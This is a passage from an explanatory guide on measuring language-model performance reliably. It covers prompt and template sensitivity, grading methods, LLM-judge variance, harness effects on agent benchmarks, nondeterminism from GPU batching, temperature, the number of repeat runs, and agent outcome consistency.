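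### Early measurements

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) studied layout alone in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent layouts of a prompt by varying the separators between its parts, the capitalization of labels and the numbering of answer options. They kept the solved examples in the prompt the same. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten layouts at random and computed the *spread*, the accuracy under the best layout minus the accuracy under the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. For Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, the spread reached 76 points. Larger models, more solved examples and training to follow instructions did not eliminate the effect.

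Layouts that suited one model often didn't suit another, which complicates comparisons between models. When either the 13- or the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model led by at least two points under one layout, switching to another layout put the other model ahead by at least two points 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items.

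Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) found in *State of What Art?* that paraphrasing the instructions changed both scores and rankings. They argued that evaluators should use many instruction templates instead of one.

### Models from 2024 and 2025

Those early models are long out of date. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on versions of common benchmarks altered in ways that were supposed to preserve the meaning. An LLM judge checked samples of every kind of alteration, and three experts also checked the riskiest kinds. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the altered prompt kept all the crucial information.

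The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the models lost. Each figure is the loss from the most damaging alteration of its kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, split words, extra spaces | Quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt | Added personas or emotional phrases | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
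| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A randomly chosen alteration would do less damage than these worst cases. Still, typos and similar errors lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score nearly as much as Llama 3.3 70B's, so greater ability had not solved the problem. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned in writing before answering, its accuracy rose, but its average loss from three harmful word-level changes fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

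A single alteration changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure counts every swap, including swaps between nearly tied models that a rerun might also have produced. Rank correlations, which equal 1 when two orders match, are more informative. Without solved examples in the prompt, they were 0.63 to 0.67 for padding with quotation marks and newlines, and 0.87 to 0.91 for split words and spaces around punctuation. Word-level errors lowered each open-weight model's score by a similar amount, 7 to 9 points, so the order changed little, while padding lowered scores by 5 to 22 points and changed the order more.

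Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in right-or-wrong grades into variance between items and variance across altered versions of the same item. The second part was about half of the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each altered prompt only once, so this part also includes random variation in the models' answers, and they treat it as an upper bound on the effect of the prompt.

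The average score can be stable even when the within-item share is large. Suppose the bank's chatbot is tested on 500 items, and a new template makes it miss 50 that it used to get right and get 45 right that it used to miss. Then 19% of the grades have changed, but the score has dropped by only one percentage point.

### Rigid grading

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the grading. They ran seven models with 12 templates on six benchmarks and graded most of the benchmarks in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method was log-likelihood scoring, which counts the option that the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. In the alternative, the model wrote its answer freely and another language model compared it with the answer key.

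The difference was very large for Gemma 2, a small Google model, on ARC-Challenge science questions. With log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation was about half a point. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 with log-likelihood scoring to 0.92 with the LLM judge.

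A program that accepts equivalent answers can grade as consistently as an LLM judge. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, a program that simplified mathematical expressions before comparing them produced model rankings as stable as the judge's.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, by Solomon Messing, reports an example of the same problem. Messing tried five templates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. One template lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies to it were cut off. Under the other four, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and prompt-related terms accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. If he had included the fifth template and marked the cut-off replies wrong, that share would have been 70%.

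The early results therefore need some caution. Sclar and colleagues mostly graded by comparing option probabilities, so their 76-point spread doesn't show how much the model's written answers would have changed. *Brittlebench* asked models to reply with an answer letter, and some of the score drops it reported could come from replies the grading program failed to read.

However, Hua and colleagues varied only the instructions and the answer format, so their results can't show that models cope with typos in the question itself, which consistently lowered scores in *Brittlebench*. Paraphrases did little harm in either study, apart from GPT-5's 5.7-point drop. Even with the judge, the rank correlation for the four open models on GPQA-Diamond was only 0.50.

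A benchmark's average score can also stay stable while the grades on individual questions change. For each benchmark, human annotators graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Overall, 73% of the questions got the same grade under every template, but on GPQA-Diamond only 52% did. This may not matter to someone comparing benchmark scores, because gains and losses largely cancel, but it can matter to a customer who asks the bank a single question.

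### Choosing a template policy

Suppose the bank tests two models with five templates. To leave sampling error aside, take these as their exact accuracies in percent:

| Template | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 80 |
| 2 | 83 | 88 |
| 3 | 82 | 86 |
| 4 | 81 | 85 |
| 5 | 80 | 61 |
| Best | 84 | 88 |
| Mean | 82 | 80 |
| Median | 82 | 85 |

With *one fixed template*, the evaluator chooses the wording before seeing any results and uses it for both models. This policy takes the least work and keeps later scores comparable. But A leads by 4 points under template 1 and B leads by 5 under template 2, so the result applies only to the chosen template. That is fine if the bank has already settled on its chatbot's instructions, because the template is then part of the product and the model's performance with other instructions doesn't matter. Customers' wording still varies, but the evaluator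 covers that by sampling their messages.

With *the best template for each model*, the evaluator tries several templates on a set of tuning items, picks the highest-scoring one for each model, and then measures both models on separate items. In this example B wins, 88 to 84. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend this method for developers building an application on a model.

Scoring the winning template on separate items matters because some of its lead on the tuning items is luck. If ten templates are equally good and each score has an independent chance error of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points too high on average. This excess grows with the number of templates tried, so without separate items, a model whose developer tried 50 would have an unfair advantage over one whose developer tried five.

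The third policy is *an average or a quantile over a sample of templates*. The evaluator collects plausible templates and estimates each model's accuracy under every one. B has the higher median, but template 5 lowers its mean by several points, to below A's. The evaluator should read B's replies to template 5 before penalizing it, in case they are correct answers in an unexpected format.

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) suggests reading the median of scores across prompt templates as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what a user with no experience of writing prompts might get. These interpretations hold only if the sampled templates resemble what such people write. Tidy paraphrases written by another language model may include nothing like a beginner's prompt, in which case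 the 5% quantile will overestimate the score a beginner would get.

### Estimating results for 100 templates

Testing every template on every item is expensive. With 100 templates and the bank's 500 items, it would take 50,000 runs. Polo and colleagues developed a method called PromptEval that estimates the full distribution from a small fraction of them. With a budget of 1,000 runs, the cost of two ordinary evaluations, it would work like this:

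1. Spread the runs evenly. At each step, take one of the templates with the fewest runs so far and pair it with the least-used item that it hasn't had yet. Each template ends up with ten items, and each item with two templates.
2. Fit a statistical model to the 1,000 grades. It gives each template *i* a quality θ and each item *j* a difficulty β.
3. For each template, add up the ten observed grades and the predicted chances of success on the other 490 items, then divide by 500.
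4. Sort the 100 estimates. The fifth lowest is the 5% quantile.

In its simplest form, the statistical model in step 2 is:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_i - \beta_j$$

Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer. The equation resembles NIST's mixed model, with a template's quality in place of an AI model's ability.

Averaging each template's ten grades would be too noisy to compare templates. At 80% accuracy, the average has a standard error of 13 points, so 100 equally good templates would appear to differ widely. PromptEval adjusts for whether a template happened to get easy or hard items. Its more advanced versions also use template features, such as the number of line breaks or a numerical summary of the text, so that results for one template inform the estimates for similar ones.

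Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on three benchmarks for which complete results were available. One was MMLU, with 15 open models each run with 100 templates. All versions of PromptEval were much more accurate than simple averaging. The versions that use template features could estimate the median well from 200 runs per task, but needed more for the extreme quantiles. In the complete MMLU results, the choice of template made relatively little difference to scores averaged over all 57 subjects, but within a single subject the gap between the best and worst template was typically around 10 points.

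The equation assumes that switching templates changes the log-odds of success by the same amount on every item. A template that causes long replies to be cut off would violate this assumption, because it would lower the odds of success only on items that need long replies. PromptEval also needs a pool of templates to start from, and Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose it.

### Variation between graders

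When a language model does the grading, the wording of its instructions can affect the results too. Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 differently worded judging prompts for AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that relies on an LLM judge. The ranking of the four judged models changed under 36% of the prompts.

Some of this variation is the judge's own randomness. A judge that picks one of two answers by flipping a coin, whatever its instructions, might choose answer A in three of four calls under one wording and one of four under another. That would look like an effect of the wording. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, remove this distortion by measuring how often separate calls with the same prompt agree. To check their method, they treated identical prompts as if they were different. With two calls per prompt, the usual calculation gave an apparent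 prompt effect of 0.041 for a Qwen judge, and the corrected one gave roughly zero.

The correction can change which judge looks more reliable. In one comparison, a Qwen judge initially seemed more sensitive to wording than a Gemma judge. After the correction, Gemma's estimated sensitivity was more than three times Qwen's.

When Feng and colleagues lowered the Qwen judge's temperature from 1 to 0, its repeated verdicts became almost perfectly consistent, but its corrected sensitivity to wording rose nearly fivefold. A judge that gives two answers nearly equal probabilities will pick each of them some of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it always picks the more probable one, and the wording of the prompt can determine which one that is. Identical verdicts on every rerun are therefore weak evidence that a judge is reliable.

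### Total evaluation error

Messing combines these sources of variation in a framework called *total evaluation error*. Suppose the evaluator uses *N* items, *V* templates, *M* judges and *R* repeated runs of each combination. At a fixed temperature, the variance of the average score is:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\sigma^2_{I}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{T}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{J}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{IT}}{NV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{IJ}}{NM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{TJ}}{VM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\epsilon}}{NVM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\rho}}{NVMR}$$

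The first three terms come from differences between items (*I*), templates (*T*) and judges (*J*). The next three are interactions. For instance, the item-judge term is large if one judge is strict about medical answers and another about legal ones. The last two cover remaining irregularities and the variation between repeated runs. (To keep the formula short, the item and template terms here include their interactions with temperature.)

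The template, judge and template-judge terms do not contain *N*, so adding items does nothing to reduce them. If the only judge is too strict, it is too strict on all 5,000 items as well as on the first 500. Suppose individual grades have a standard deviation of 40 points, templates differ by 2 points and judges by 3, and ignore the interactions. The standard errors, in percentage points, are then:

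| Items | Templates | Judges | Standard error from items alone | Full standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| 500 | 5 | 3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

With ten times as many items, the reported error bar shrinks to about a third of its size, but the actual uncertainty hardly changes. Messing found this effect when he used LLM judges to score pairs of model answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on such pairs. Ordinary 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 pairs, but with 2,000 pairs they contained the target value, an average over three judges and five prompts, only 78% of the time. The test therefore measured agreement with that average, not with human voters.

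To find out which terms matter, the evaluator can run a small pilot study. They test a few items with every combination of the templates and judges that might reasonably be used, then fit a mixed model to the results to estimate each variance. They can then enter different values of *N*, *V*, *M* and *R* into the formula and compare the expected precision with the cost.

The main sources of variance differed greatly between two of the benchmarks Messing analyzed. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, which funded his work, three LLM judges assessed 141 responses from four AI systems. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and the interactions of judges with items and templates for another 29%. The wording of the judging prompt on its own contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the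 standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design that cost 120 times as much reduced it by only another 5%. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. The best use of the budget there was to add questions until the pool ran out, and only then to add templates.

In the safety study and another on political ideology, the naive standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so correcting them made the error bars about two to three times as wide.

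Those corrections are uncertain, because three judges give only a rough idea of how much judges differ in general. Leaving out one judge at a time changed the judge-related share of the variance from 73% to between 68% and 83%. The corrected intervals also allow for judges outside the panel, so they are too wide for an evaluator who cares only about these three. If all three judges are too lenient about the same kind of answer, averaging their scores doesn't remove that error. Detecting it requires answers that people have already graded reliably.

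Results from one pilot may not apply to another task, or even to another measure on the same task. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but only 4% in how many there were. Some of the prompts explicitly encouraged creativity, so the 36% is not just the effect of rewording the same request.

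Statistical tests that ignore shared wordings can also find differences that don't exist. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, had language models play shoppers and asked whether they would buy a product described in a short message. The researchers split 50 rewordings of one message about sneakers into two groups and compared the groups as if they were rival messages. A valid test at the 5% level should find a difference about 5% of the time, but in some settings standard paired tests found one more than 80% of the time. Each rewording tended to push many of the simulated shoppers in the same direction, so their answers were not independent, much like scores within a cluster of items.

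Helm and Priebe fixed this by averaging over the shoppers and treating each rewording as one observation. This test was better at detecting a real difference with 20 rewordings repeated five times each than with five rewordings repeated 20 times each, for the same number of calls.

### The harness as part of the test

For agents, the harness can matter far more than the wording. ARC-AGI-3 (unrelated to ARC-Challenge) is a benchmark in which an agent has to explore unfamiliar games and work out their rules and goals without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the same OpenAI model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, at a cost of $19,000.

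The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ in what the model can use from its earlier steps. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which shortens long conversations so the model can continue from its earlier work. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes the Standard harness as provider-neutral and the adapter as specific to OpenAI.

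According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points more than it scored with the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the games it solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) with the adapter.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%. TNW acknowledges making this mistake in its launch coverage. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described in July how Sol did much better with a harness that retained its reasoning and used compaction.

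Astra's Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, since every model is tested under the same conditions. Its adapter score is a better guide to what a developer could achieve with OpenAI's own tools. Neither score measures the model on its own, because it can't play the games without some harness.

Harness effects are usually smaller than this, but they can be larger than the gaps between models. Messing reanalyzed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, using 22,198 trials of 17 models in six harnesses. The leaderboard's error bars cover only variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When he included the variation between harnesses, the error bars overlapped for all 16 pairs.

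That analysis treats harnesses as interchangeable versions of the same test, like paraphrases of a prompt. This is harder to defend when one harness preserves information that another discards. Averaging Astra's two results would give about 81%, which doesn't reflect its performance in either set-up ARC Prize tested.

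## Repeating a test: why the same input gives different answers

An evaluator can fix the items, the template, the harness and the grader and still get a different score the next day. The bank's chatbot might explain the pending hotel charge correctly on Monday, then tell the same customer on Tuesday that she paid twice. This answer noise has five main causes:

1. *Sampling temperature.* The software usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, and a higher temperature makes the draws more varied.
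2. *Random seed.* The draws come from a generator that turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. Another seed gives other draws.
3. *Numerical differences.* The chips that run the model round their results, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on what else the server is processing.
4. *Silent changes by the provider.* A company that offers a model over the internet may update it or substitute a cheaper version without telling its users.
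5. *Tools and environments.* An agent may visit a web page that has changed since the last run, or open a database that its own last run altered.

### Temperature and seed

The model first computes a raw score *z*, called a *logit*, for each token *j*. The software then turns the logits into probabilities, using the temperature *T*:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.5, these become 69% and 31%, and as *T* approaches zero, the first token's probability approaches 100%. The formula doesn't work at exactly zero, so at that setting the software always takes the most likely token, which is known as *greedy decoding*.

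The same input can give different answers even with greedy decoding, or with a fixed seed at a nonzero temperature, because the logits vary slightly from run to run. If the logits were identical, either method would in theory give the same output every time.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them one after another, 100 + 0.4 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100. The same happens twice more, so the total is 100. If it adds them in pairs, it gets 100 from the first pair and 0.8 from the second, and their sum, 100.8, rounds to 101.

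*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a busy server can switch between these two orders. Most language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many processors that work in parallel. To use them fully, the server groups requests from different users into a *batch*. If a request is alone in its batch, the GPU may split each of its sums between two processors and combine the halves. With four requests, there is enough work to keep the processors busy without splitting sums, so each processor adds up whole sums from start to finish. The same request therefore produces slightly different logits in the two cases.

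This matters when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a model choosing between "know" and "have". In one run "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. After a switch like this, the model continues from a different word, so the rest of the answer can differ too.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues that the same input can give seemingly random answers because the server batches it with other users' requests, which the user can't control. The paper rejects the common explanation that the variation comes from the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time, and the operations a language model normally needs to produce text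 don't depend on which processor finishes first. A server that received exactly the same requests in the same batches would therefore give the same outputs.

Horace He asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

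### How large the numerical noise is

In *Beyond Reproducibility* (January 2026), Fu, Martínez and colleagues measured the probabilities that models assign to tokens. They gave four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters ten multiple-choice questions, 50 times each, and filled the rest of each batch with other questions. They repeated this on four types of chip and compared runs only up to the first token where any of them diverged.

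Across the 50 runs, about 90% of the probabilities for the ten most likely tokens at each step varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The noise was mostly in tokens with probabilities between roughly 10% and 90%, because of how logits are converted into probabilities. With two candidate tokens, a small change δ in the difference between their logits changes the probability by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ. If δ is 0.04, a 50% probability moves by one percentage point, but a 99% probability moves by only 0.04 points.

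The noise was similar in size for all four models and all four chips. Fu and colleagues conclude that some models give less stable answers because their most likely next tokens are more often close in probability, or because their answers are longer, either of which gives the noise more chances to change the answer. They suggest that evaluators could estimate a model's sensitivity from the token probabilities of a single run.

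Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores by running four small models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. The two models that didn't write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points. The 9-point figure is partly due to the test's small size, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same reasoning model varied by only 1 point.

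These results used BF16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps only two to three significant digits. With the 32-bit format FP32, the variation on AIME'24 disappeared. On MATH500 with BF16, more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers diverged at some point, compared with 2.2% with FP32.

Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches when they changed the other requests in the batch, while Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller batches when they changed the number of GPUs. Because the studies changed different things, their results don't necessarily conflict, and neither provides a general rule for choosing a stable batch size.

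At temperatures above zero, numerical noise makes a fixed seed unreliable but probably adds little to the noise in a score, although Fu and colleagues expect it to matter there too. If a token's probability moves from 50% to 52%, a draw with the same seed changes about one time in 50, while ordinary sampling already picks the other token about half the time. Averaging more samples also reduces the effect. With BF16 and random sampling, the AIME'24 accuracy of the least stable model Yuan and colleagues tested varied across set-ups by 1.7 points when averaged over 16 answers per problem, and by 0.4 points with 64. Using FP32 did not reduce the variation with 64 answers.

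### The cost of identical answers

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU routines, known as *kernels*, to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these *batch-invariant* kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. The kernels are slower because a fixed order can't be adjusted to suit the amount of work. In a separate test with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

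vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, have adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the SGLang version. Later measurements suggest that the cost can be higher on a busy server. In *LLM-42* (2026), adding a single request that needed deterministic output slowed the whole batch by 56%. Zhao and colleagues found losses of up to 74%. Their alternative keeps the fast kernels but always presents them with the same amount of work, processing each prompt alone and then padding every batch to a fixed size. This handled 15% to 324% more work than batch-invariant kernels. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more delay for its own deterministic system, but that is the developer's figure for its own product.

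Yuan and colleagues report that FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. They reduced the memory needed by 34% by storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32.

A server may split a long prompt into chunks, reuse stored results from earlier requests, or guess several tokens ahead and then check them. According to *Vosti* (2026), all of these can change what the kernels receive, so the entire system has to be deterministic, not just the kernels. Even then, Zhao and colleagues promise identical output only when the hardware, software, number format and division of the model among GPUs stay the same.

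Identical output is very useful for finding bugs, since an engineer can reproduce a failure exactly. It does less to make a score accurate. If the chatbot would misread the hotel charge in 30% of ordinary runs, a deterministic server would still return the same answer every time, and the evaluator would not discover the error rate.

### Changes that more repeats will not reveal

Suppose the bank runs every item ten times on one afternoon in March, and the provider updates the model in April. The ten runs agree closely, but they don't measure the model customers are using in May. Averaging reduces random variation around a stable value, and an update changes the value itself. To detect such a change, the evaluator can regularly rerun a fixed set of items, several times each, and check whether the success rates have moved by more than answer noise would explain. A single changed answer is weak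 evidence of an update, because a busy server can also change an answer.

With agents, one run can affect the next. If the bank's agent refunds the hotel charge on its first run and nobody restores the database, the second run starts with the refund already in place and so tests a different item. Evaluators can avoid this by restoring the same starting state before each run, but they can't do so for the live web, where pages, search results and prices change. They can save copies of the pages the agent needs, but an agent that looks for other pages won't find them.

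### How many repeats to run

Let *V* be the variance between items and *W* the average variance within an item. With *n* items and *K* runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{1}{n}\left(V+\frac{W}{K}\right)$$

Repeats reduce only the second term. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* works through a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. The variance of such a uniform distribution is 1/12, so *V* = 1/12. The within-item variance *x*(1 − *x*), averaged over all chances of success *x*, is 1/2 − 1/3, so *W* = 1/6. With one run per item, the two add up to 1/4. With *K* runs, the share of this variance that remains is (1 + 2/*K*)/3:

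| Runs per item | Variance remaining | Standard error with 500 items (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 67% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.6 |
| 6 | 44% | 1.5 |
| No limit | 33% | 1.3 |

Two runs cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises increasing *K* until *W*/*K* is small compared with *V*.

If new items are available, they are a better use of the same number of runs. Running 500 items twice gives a standard error of 1.8 points, and running 1,000 items once gives 1.6. Repeats make sense when items are scarce, or when they cost much more to write and check than to run. Suppose each item costs *a* and each run costs *b*. A fixed budget then buys a number of items proportional to 1/(*a* + *Kb*), so the variance is proportional to (*V* + *W*/*K*)(*a* + *Kb*). Only two terms of this product depend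 on *K*, namely *VKb* and *Wa*/*K*. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

$$K=\sqrt{\frac{W}{V}\cdot\frac{a}{b}}$$

In Miller's example, *W*/*V* is 2. If an expert charges $50 to write and check an item and a run costs $1, the best *K* is 10. If an item costs only 50 cents, the best *K* is 1. The best *K* also depends on the model. With $50 items, it is about five for the consistent model from the first section, which got its two kinds of question right 90% and 10% of the time, and about 35 for the erratic one. A pilot study like the one in the previous section can supply estimates of *V* and *W*.

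The number of repeats an evaluator needs can also depend on what they measure, even when the outputs are the same. In the plastic-bottle study, Haase and colleagues found that differences between runs of the same model and prompt made up 11% of the total variance in originality but 34% in the number of ideas.

All of this concerns generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, *V* drops out of the formula. Repeats also reduce answer noise in paired comparisons.

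A common mistake is to treat repeated answers to the same item as if they came from separate items. In Miller's example, with four runs of 500 items, applying the usual formula to all 2,000 answers gives a standard error of 1.1 points, but the correct figure is 1.6. To get the correct figure, the evaluator first averages the four scores for each item and then computes the standard error from the 500 averages.

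For some tests, evaluators can remove answer noise without repeating the test. If a model has to answer with a single letter, its probability for the correct letter equals its average score over infinitely many runs. This doesn't work when the model reasons in writing before it answers, and the previous section's warnings about grading by option probabilities still apply.

### The case against lowering the temperature

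*Adding Error Bars to Evals* argues against setting the temperature to zero to get a stable score with less computation. Suppose the model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly at temperature 1 is again spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, the model always picks the likelier answer, so it gets every question right where that chance is above one half and every question wrong where it is below.

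The variance within items is now zero, but the variance between them has risen from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is 1/4 at either temperature, so a single run is no more precise than before. At temperature 1, the evaluator could have reduced the total to nearly 1/12 by repeating the test, but at temperature zero repeating it has no effect on the variance. With 500 items, the lowest achievable standard error rises from 1.3 points to 2.2. The score looks more stable because it is the same each time, but it is no closer to the model's accuracy on other questions.

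Lowering the temperature can also change the accuracy. If the items' chances of success at temperature 1 are spread evenly from one third to 1, average accuracy at that temperature is 67%. Accuracy at temperature zero is 75%, because three quarters of the items have a chance above one half. Reporting 75% for a product that runs at temperature 1 would overstate how often its users get correct answers.

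The argument holds exactly only for one-token answers. In a longer answer, choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't necessarily produce the answer the model would give most often, so accuracy could go up or down. This makes it even harder to predict results at one temperature from a test at another.

Temperature zero is the right choice when the deployed system uses it, because the test then shows how the model behaves at that setting. If the bank's chatbot will run at temperature zero, the bank should test it that way, with a few repeats to check for numerical noise. Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs at a nonzero temperature when the evaluator has the resources, and FP32 for anyone who relies on a single greedy run. Providers of many reasoning models don't let users set the temperature.

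### What averages hide about agents

Repeats make an average more precise. They also show how much results vary between runs, which can matter in itself for an agent that acts without supervision. For example, two agents might both succeed 60% of the time, but Agent A always completes the same 60% of tasks and never completes the others, while Agent B has a 60% chance of completing any task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
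|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Succeeds at least once in five runs | 60% | 99% |
| Succeeds in all five runs | 60% | 8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

The bank could use agent A for the tasks it handles well and send the rest to staff. No task is safe to hand over to agent B. But if a person can check five attempts and keep the best, B is much more useful than A.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose *outcome consistency*, the measure in the last row of the table, to tell such agents apart. The evaluator runs each of *M* tasks several times, computes the success rate *p̂* for each task, and averages:

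$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline agent approves the same refund request three times and denies it twice, so the task contributes only 0.04. The formula above corrects an error in an earlier preprint.

Outcome consistency, *C*, also gives the average within-item variance, *W*. Because (2*p* − 1)² equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), *W* is (1 − *C*)/4, so the same repeated runs can also help the evaluator choose *K*. With few runs, however, the measure overstates consistency. After five runs, agent B would score about 0.23 on average instead of 0.04, because some tasks will split 5–0 or 4–1 by luck. Multiplying 1 − *C* by *K*/(*K* − 1) corrects for this.

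The consistency score also depends on accuracy, even though Rabanser and colleagues present their measures as independent of it. An agent that fails every task scores a perfect 1, and an agent with 95% accuracy can't score below 0.81. The score is therefore most useful for comparing agents with similar accuracy.

Two agents can reach the same outcome by different routes, so the paper adds measures of *trajectory consistency*. One compares how often each type of action occurs in different runs. Another counts how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one run's sequence of actions into another's. *Resource consistency* compares the use of resources such as time and tokens. An agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one attempt and 50,000 on the next is hard for a company to budget for. Some variety is harmless or even useful, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out trajectory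 consistency where creative work benefits from different approaches.

They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran each task from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench, five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. Outcome consistency was low across the models, even with the temperature set to zero wherever possible. The agents tended to use the same types of actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

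Over the 24 months these models span, accuracy rose steadily, but an overall score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. τ-bench runs in a closed simulation while GAIA uses the live web, so some of the inconsistency on GAIA may come from the environment rather than the agents. The study used one harness design per benchmark, and other designs might give different results.

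Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by the same group, asks NIST to treat several runs per item as a basic requirement. NIST's draft presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. If the evaluator only wants an average, spending the budget on new items is usually better. One run per task can't show whether an agent can be trusted with that task, and even five may not be enough if the task is important, because the Wilson interval for five successes in five attempts starts at 57%.

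### What to record for a rerun

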